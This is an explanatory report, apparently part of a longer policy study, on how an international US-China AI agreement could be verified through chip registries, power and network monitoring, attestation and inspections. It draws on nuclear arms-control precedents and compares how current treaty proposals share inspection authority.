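Governments can refuse inspectors, and companies can hire them away. Technical automation, meaning checks by software or devices such as power meters, would avoid both problems and bring fewer foreigners into sensitive buildings. Devices could take over much of the counting and record-keeping under an AI agreement, but they cannot yet show what a data centre's chips have been computing if a major government is determined to hide it. Even with better devices, people would have to decide whose equipment to trust and how to respond to odd readings.

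Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used in a large training run, and whether the model a government submits for testing is the one it uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and arranged more than 20 methods in six layers. Three layers consist of devices: security features inside AI chips, recorders on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

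A November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections fit most naturally under oversight, repeated calculations under proof, and monitored chips or cables under infrastructure. The paper presents the three approaches as complementary and their mechanisms as being at different stages of maturity, which gives little support for replacing inspectors altogether.

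### Counting and locating chips

Counting chips is the most mature check. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so a registry could track each new chip from the plant to a data centre. Inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the registry, and cameras and monitored exits would show whether any chips were removed between visits.

Chips could also help to prove their location. A server sends a signal, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area to a region, but not to a building. The method works only if nobody can extract the key, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against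 a major government with physical access to them. In 2024 they thought secure remote location was at least two years away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) still say location checks would take about a year to introduce.

A registry misses chips that nobody registers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect governments could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

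Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One image classifier found every site above that level in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with a thousand chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket. These findings come from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

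The agreed cap on training determines how much a hidden site matters. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 116 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the strictest proposal Koopmanschap and Barten compared, a thousand chips could exceed the limit in under twelve days. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner actively conceals it.

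### Power and network traffic

An H100 chip needs about one kilowatt, including its share of the server. A meter on a site's electricity supply can therefore show whether roughly the declared number of chips is running, but not what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could look at the code of an approved job once and record its power pattern for comparison with later meter readings. Baker and colleagues would use power readings to estimate a site's total computing, then check that the declared jobs account for all of it.

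Meters already exist, but nobody yet has a dependable way to work out from their readings how much computing was done. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips were 5 per cent too low, the work of 5,000 chips would go unnoticed. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under eight months, so an error that looks harmless at each quarterly visit could add up to a violation.

Network traffic reveals more about the work itself, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results. A network tap copies data as they pass along a cable. The host would object to the copies leaving the building, since they could contain the model, so designers separate recording from checking. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the host commits to a record as the work happens, and checkers later examine random samples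 in a facility with no outside connection. One way to lock in the record is to calculate a fingerprint from the data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's inputs and outputs without a processor that both sides must trust. The method yields raw evidence of what the chips handled, and further checks must establish whether the job was declared accurately and whether the agreement allows it. Engineers are building such tools, but they need to know what to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a developer of verification devices, asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can test only one kind.

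Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler way to use the cables, which is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry written answers to customers but not the data that groups need to exchange in a large training run. This would work with existing equipment, and nobody would have to read the host's code. The limit would also hamper permitted work with images and video, and new training methods might work with slower connections. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless rate it among the most effective options if governments need verification soon. Confirming that nobody had changed the cabling would still require inspectors and cameras.

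### What ran on a chip

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software it has run. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed secret data into a chip, run a program both have approved, and see only the result. An American test could in principle run on a Chinese model this way without either government seeing the other's files.

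Nvidia and Huawei have both introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. Of the six layers, Baker and colleagues expect chip features to give the fullest view of what chips do, but they think skilled attackers could defeat current versions. Many older chips might need replacing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that new designs would take more than a year to make up most of the world's computing power. Attestation would also miss any site whose owner never connected it to the system.

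Checkers can verify a training run by repeating part of it. The host declares the code, the data and intermediate results, and the checkers redo randomly chosen segments on separate machines. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the checkers repeat k of them, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Sixty samples give a 95 per cent chance if 5 per cent of the segments are false, but only about 45 per cent if 1 per cent are false. Raising that to 95 per cent takes around 300 samples, or 3 per cent of a run of 10,000 segments.

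Re-running the computations takes little computing power, but it needs a data centre that both governments trust with some of their most valuable secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes building one and adding single-purpose checking devices to ordinary data centres. It argues that data-centre rules could be verified within a few years, given serious effort.

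Re-running a declared job confirms that it took place, but cannot reveal jobs that nobody declared. Most of these methods also depend on declarations, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

Baker and colleagues point out that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the route with the lowest risk. If three independent checks each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a false record, together they would expose it 87.5 per cent of the time. But if a hidden data centre has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, a cheater will build one instead. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus mostly on declared sites, although hidden ones are likely to become unmanageable first.

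Whistleblowers, interviews and spies are the main ways to find hidden sites too small for satellites to recognise, and Baker and colleagues think these methods could be ready soonest. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. In the next few years, inspectors are therefore more likely to do the work of missing devices than to be replaced by automation.

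Both studies consider using AI systems as inspectors. An AI system could examine a secret model inside a sealed facility and release only a short verdict, whereas a human inspector would remember what he saw. Scher and Thiergart say that this approach depends on favourable developments in AI. The two governments would also have to agree on which system to use, and a company from one of the two countries would probably have built it.

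### The network that listens for nuclear tests

The best precedent for rivals sharing evidence collected by machines is the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996. The Vienna-based CTBTO runs the network, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete, according to the organisation's *International Monitoring System Map*. The stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material.

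CTBTO (2025) reported to the treaty's members that the network had 301 stations in place by 30 June 2025 and that the organisation had certified 292 of them. According to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, 307 of the 337 facilities, including laboratories, had certificates that November. The facilities also need long-term upkeep once they are built, which CTBTO (2026) describes as a central focus of the past year.

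The stations send their data to Vienna, where the organisation processes them and gives every signatory the same data and analyses. Governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion. In Korea, Polish and Czechoslovak members could keep a team's report from going further, but no member of the test-ban organisation can vote to withhold a seismic record. The draft AI agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would guarantee full information only to the United States and China.

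NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs stations for the network, reports in *About the Treaty* that the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, the last in 2017, and that the organisation shared the data with other governments. After the February 2013 test, a station in Japan did not pick up radioactive gas until 55 days later, so until then the evidence was mainly a tremor. The delay did little harm, because North Korea announced its tests. The Security Council, including China and Russia, imposed or tightened sanctions after each one.

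The network has been less decisive when the suspect denied the charge. In February 2026 the American government accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, but that they were too weak to determine their cause from those data alone. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these were far smaller. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel that autumn to learn how to recognise muffled nuclear tests. Having the same data did not settle the dispute, but it did narrow it to events at the edge of what the network can detect.

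Hosts can also stop sending data. In August 2019, days after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian air-sampling stations stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary.

He could say so because the treaty is not in force. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have done so, and nine of them have not. The United States and China have signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand an on-site inspection. Even then, an inspection would need 30 votes on a council of 51, so an abstention would help the accused, unlike under the chemical weapons rule. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection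 in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant. The treaty provides for inspectors because a distant sensor may not show what caused a tremor.

The comparison has an important limit, because an explosion in China shakes the ground in Kazakhstan but a training run sends no comparable signal across a border. Apart from satellites, nearly every sensor in an AI agreement would be inside the building it monitored, where the host could unplug it. An agreement would therefore need to treat an unexplained gap in the data as a breach, or at least as grounds for an immediate visit.

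### Decisions that remain political

Whoever makes a device has to persuade the other side that it contains no hidden functions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, after American legislators had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. Secure boot raises the same issue, since the manufacturer normally decides which system software a chip can load. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to give that authority to a verifier, but the two governments would still have to choose one.

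Certification can look partisan too. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about American export controls, consider the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, exporters and accredited auditors as possible checkers. China would accept an auditor only if it had a say in accreditation. In the commentary *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects that American institutions write the standards by which American companies' models count as safe. Dong prefers tamper-evident records and cryptographic proof, which suggests that some Chinese experts might find devices easier to accept than foreign assessors.

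The same reading can count as compliance or a violation, depending on the threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but arguments over Soviet cheating held up the treaty in the US Senate, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion with a formula of the form m = a + b log₁₀Y, where m is the magnitude of the tremor, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the geology and the instruments.

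American estimates of Soviet yields relied heavily on experience in Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. If that difference added 0.35 to the magnitude of a Soviet test, and magnitude rose by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, the Nevada formula would overstate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal test of 100 kilotons would look like one of 290. An AI agreement would contain similar constants, such as the power a chip needs for a given amount of computing, or how closely a repeated calculation must match the original.

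Someone also has to repair the devices. A broken recorder leaves the same kind of gap as missing job records, so repairs have to be quick. The host's technicians could make them fastest, but the other side would trust them least.

Device faults would also produce false alarms. With 40 sites and ten devices at each, one false alarm per device per year would mean more than one a day. A council split between two camps could not vote on them all, so professional staff would have to sort them. Baker and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous finding could lead to a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the chips, or partial penalties, but they do not say which organisation should choose. *How to Catch a GPU* also does not settle who would run the system, or how the United States and China would confirm each other's domestic enforcement.

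No device would help at an undeclared site, because nobody would have installed one there. If a satellite image or a whistleblower pointed to a suspect building, the rules for challenge inspections would matter as much as they would without devices.

### Building the devices together

The best answer to distrust of the devices is to develop them jointly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the American and Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada that August, and Americans measured one in Kazakhstan in September. Each side could then compare its remote readings with on-site measurements. The governments agreed on new verification rules, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in December 1990. Relations were improving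 quickly by then, so the experiment was not the only cause, but it gave negotiators data that both sides had helped to produce.

American and Chinese engineers could start with the simplest equipment. Scher and Thiergart favour placing a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that reveals or resists tampering. The processor would need far less power than the AI chip, so it would be easier to design and examine. Older manufacturing methods might suffice, which would also help keep the project clear of American export controls. Baker and colleagues call for open designs that outsiders can study, but they list confirming that a finished chip matches its published design as an unsolved problem.

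Random selection would help with that. Suppose a joint factory makes 1,000 devices, and each government picks 50 at random to take home and dismantle. If someone had altered 5 per cent of the batch, each government would have a better than 90 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device, though its engineers would still have to recognise the alteration. Inspectors could then install the remaining devices at sites chosen by lot, so that nobody knew in advance where each device would go.

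Shih and colleagues also discuss how to do verification research that both countries can trust. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any American government programme to build human-level AI include a dedicated verification project and seek international cooperation on standards. Such work could begin before there is an agreement to verify, as the 1988 experiment preceded ratification. But it would reveal some of what each side knows about protecting and attacking chips, so security agencies on both sides would probably resist it.

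Scher and Thiergart estimated that the small processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. If joint work began in early 2027 and went to plan, the devices would be in place between 2029 and early 2030.

The body would then need fewer people for routine visits. If two inspectors spent two days at each of 40 sites four times a year, checking seals and replacing faulty equipment, the visits would take 640 working days, or 1,280 with preparation and reports. That is about six full-time inspectors instead of the 44 estimated earlier. Six would be too few to search a large undeclared site at short notice, so the body would have to keep others trained and on call.

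## How do current proposals share out power, and could the two powers do without third countries?

Somebody has to send the people or devices that do the checking, read what they find and decide how to respond. Current proposals mostly give this authority to the United States and China together, or to the United States and its allies. None of the proposals described here gives two camps equal seats, with or without nonaligned members, as the Cold War commissions did.

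### A council of two

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

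The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint a director-general and approve challenge inspections. Any decision to act would need both votes. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections and keep the chip registers, and either power could veto its decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a training limit alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

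A run above 10²² operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much computing in a week, so a university in Lyon might need both inspectors' approval for a modest experiment. The two countries would also place auditors in selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories, and interview researchers.

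In Korea a two-two split left the host free to carry on. Here either inspector could stop the run by refusing, so deadlock would favour restraint. An inspector could abuse this power to hold up a rival's harmless work, but would have to expect the rival to do the same in return.

The Technical Body would have to pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. Each government would also run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence agencies. Other members would have no such right to the data, although the Council could invite some of them to its discussions and share sensitive information with them.

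Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for this concentration of power. No agreement would work without both countries, each would insist on reaching its own conclusions, and rules that only a few governments can change are quicker to update. They leave open which other states might join the Council, but because it decides by consensus, every new member would have a veto. A nonaligned member could therefore block a decision that both powers wanted, but it could not break a tie as India could in Vietnam.

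They also liken the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The resemblance is slight, because the Board was able to find Iran in non-compliance despite three votes against, whereas a council of two could never make such a finding against either member.

### The accused would have a veto

Any member could request a challenge inspection, but the Council would also have to approve it unanimously, so China could veto an inspection in Gansu and the United States could veto one in Nevada. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its most useful feature, that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it.

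Under their access rules, a host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, compared with up to five days under the chemical treaty. But the inspectors would need the host's approval, and no country would have to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

The draft does, however, depend less on challenge inspections than the chemical treaty does. Every cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a secret project could also take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes, without waiting for the Council's approval. A government that vetoed an inspection despite strong evidence would therefore be taking a serious risk.

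If China refused to open a suspect building, the United States could impose sanctions and, if they failed, decide on its own evidence whether to attack. That is an alarming substitute for an inspection. Giving both governments the right to a few inspections without a vote would be a safer way to find out what the building contained.

### What other members would get

Countries outside the Council would have very little say. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them, and other members could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Each member would send a representative to the division that classifies AI research, but either power could veto that division's decisions too.

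The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Under the draft, it would need American and Chinese consent for each sale of chip-making equipment, even to another member. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would probably not be able to sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that already lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites.

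Members would also promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. If American forces disabled a data centre in Indonesia because they believed a Chinese company was using it for a banned run, the Council would review the attack afterwards. But the United States could apparently veto any finding against itself, and Indonesia would have no vote. A departing member would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

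In return, only members could buy AI chips, and the Council's members would pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other country. That may be right for countries that import all their chips, but it is less clear for the Netherlands, which could make the agreement much harder to enforce by staying out.

### Allies first, or everyone at the table

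Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency out of the network of government AI safety institutes formed by the United States, its allies and Singapore. The agency would write standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Its auditors might eventually enter data centres, perhaps only to check whether anyone had tampered with monitoring features on randomly chosen chips.

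Belfield thought in 2024 that such an agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to export controls, and American and allied fears of espionage. Access to advanced chips would attract members, and the supply chain was concentrated enough for a handful of allied governments to control it. He acknowledged that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement.

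An allied agency would avoid most of the problems of a divided council and could develop inspection methods that China might later accept. But it could not tell the American government what Chinese laboratories were training, which Washington would most want to know. Chinese officials might also find it hard to join on equal terms once American allies had written the rules.

OpenAI has backed a global organisation led by the United States that would include China from the start, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes for the sake of analysis that China and the NATO countries sign an agreement and press others to join. If each country had one vote, China would face 32 NATO members. The paper covers how such an agreement should end, not how to allocate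 votes, but Beijing would certainly raise the question.

Nonaligned states have more seats in bodies that don't carry out inspections. All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has many founders from the developing world, and so far it doesn't carry out inspections either.

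The American think tank IFP suggests a technical role for other countries instead. Its 2026 report recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, while countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. These countries could then supply expertise and equipment without having a vote that either power might try to buy.

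### How the United States and Russia inspected each other

The United States and China could also do without an international body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes a bilateral deal, which might include reciprocal verification, from a multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are the main precedent for a bilateral deal.

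In 1972 the American and Soviet governments first agreed to limit missiles and missile defences. They would check each other by national technical means, such as satellites, without inspections, and neither would interfere with the other's satellites. This worked for large objects. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty on missile defences.

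The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, introduced inspectors. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also station inspectors outside one of the other's former missile plants. These inspectors could weigh departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray them, but could not enter the plant.

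New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, with up to ten inspections at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the host opened its front end so that they could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. By March 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, about as many as the quotas allowed.

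Neither side needed the other's vote to use its inspection quota, and the inspectors did not have to agree with their hosts on a conclusion. A joint commission discussed complaints but could not cancel a visit. Like the Korean commission, the arrangement was evenly balanced and had no neutral member, yet no tied vote stopped an inspection in nine years.

A host's refusal did eventually stop the inspections. The two governments suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western restrictions on visas and flights prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and Washington withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without another inspection.

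Using satellites and other intelligence, the State Department still judged that there had been no large-scale breach of the treaty, though it could no longer certify that Russia was respecting the warhead limit. An AI agreement could lose its inspectors in the same way, for example during a crisis over Taiwan. Satellites would then still show a new data centre, but not what an existing one was training.

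New START's quota of 18 inspections a year would also be too small for AI. Suppose 20 of the 40 large sites assumed earlier were in China. American inspectors would make only four or five visits during a ninety-day training run, so a given site would have about a one-in-five chance of being visited in that time. Visiting every site four times a year would take 80 inspections. A missile that inspectors miss will probably still exist the following year, but a finished training run leaves only records and a model that fits on a few disks.

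### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a shared organisation. Both had military governments until the 1980s, and both had built uranium enrichment plants without international inspection. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro.

Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of ABACC's commission. An Argentine and a Brazilian run the secretariat and alternate in the top post. Most of the inspectors have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear sector and work for ABACC when it calls on them. They inspect the other country's plants, and during a mission they answer to the secretariat, not to their governments. The IAEA also inspects both countries, in coordination with ABACC.

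ABACC's commission is split two against two, like the Korean one, but it has operated for more than thirty years without a comparable breakdown. The presidents of the two countries had toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, so the agency formalised trust that already existed. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and neither thought its security depended on keeping a technological lead. ABACC has never had to deal with a government determined to cheat, so its record does not show how it would cope with one.

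The agency still offers a useful idea for inspectors. Rival governments could supply the experts while a common secretariat chose the sites, issued the instructions and kept the records. Brazil has also shown that a country can be inspected and still keep some secrets. It hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and after a dispute in 2004 the IAEA accepted better access to the surrounding equipment without a full view of the machines.

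| Arrangement | Who decides on an inspection | Who inspects | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The United States and China together, for challenge inspections | American and Chinese inspectors at training sites; a team acceptable to accuser and accused for challenges | Both powers see everything; others see what the Council shares |
| Belfield's agency | The agency, at sites its members agree to open | The agency's auditors | The agency, which gives its members assurances |
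| New START | Each side, up to 18 times a year | Officials from the other side | The two governments |
| ABACC | The common secretariat | Argentines in Brazil, Brazilians in Argentina | The secretariat, both governments and the IAEA |

### Could the two powers manage alone?

Rivals have a strong motive to inspect each other thoroughly. An American inspector who suspected a hidden training run in China would have good reason to keep asking for the records, whereas an inspector from a country that depended on Chinese trade might let the matter drop. The American's report would also have to convince only his own government, which would believe him more readily than it would believe a Pole or an Indian.

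If either the United States or China needed other countries to join in sanctions over AI, those countries would doubt its accusations against the other. The United States met similar doubts from 2014, when it accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied it, the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and there was no international inspectorate to examine the missile. NATO's members did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the following year.

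The two powers would also need other countries' permission to inspect data centres abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union obtained similar permission for the INF Treaty. In 1987 American missiles covered by the treaty were in Britain, West Germany, Italy and Belgium, with a base prepared for more in the Netherlands, and Soviet ones were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. These countries signed separate agreements to admit the other side's inspectors, but they had no vote on how the treaty worked. All were allies of the superpower whose missiles they hosted or had agreed to host. Indonesia and the Emirates are not allied in that way with either Washington or Beijing, so they could ask for more in return.

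A country outside the agreement could also build its own systems while the two powers held back. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) notes that governments are investing heavily in national computing infrastructure. Finke treats an outside country's progress as a representative reason for a signatory to withdraw. In his example, a country that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a site for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, rather than the twelve in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The shorter period would let a signatory respond in time but would give its rival less warning.

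The most serious objection to mutual inspection is that it shows secrets to the competitor who would benefit most from them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access, security and relative advantage could disrupt even talks on AI safety. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a Chinese inspector reading an American laboratory's job records would probably learn more than an American inspector would learn in China. Covers over warheads solved a similar problem because inspectors only needed to count the warheads. An AI inspector would need to know what the chips had computed, which is much closer to the secret itself. Cryptographic checks, which Lawfare has presented as a way round this problem, would help only if both sides trusted the equipment.

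China has some experience of mutual inspection. A 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan limits forces near their common borders and lets the parties inspect each other, but it covers only troops and conventional weapons. China has never let American officials inspect its nuclear forces, and its government may regard its best AI laboratories as nearly as sensitive.

Third countries might be more useful as custodians than as judges. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, the idea of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This would give the hosts leverage without a seat on the Council. But Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a country that each trusted to seize the other's chips and not to seize its own.
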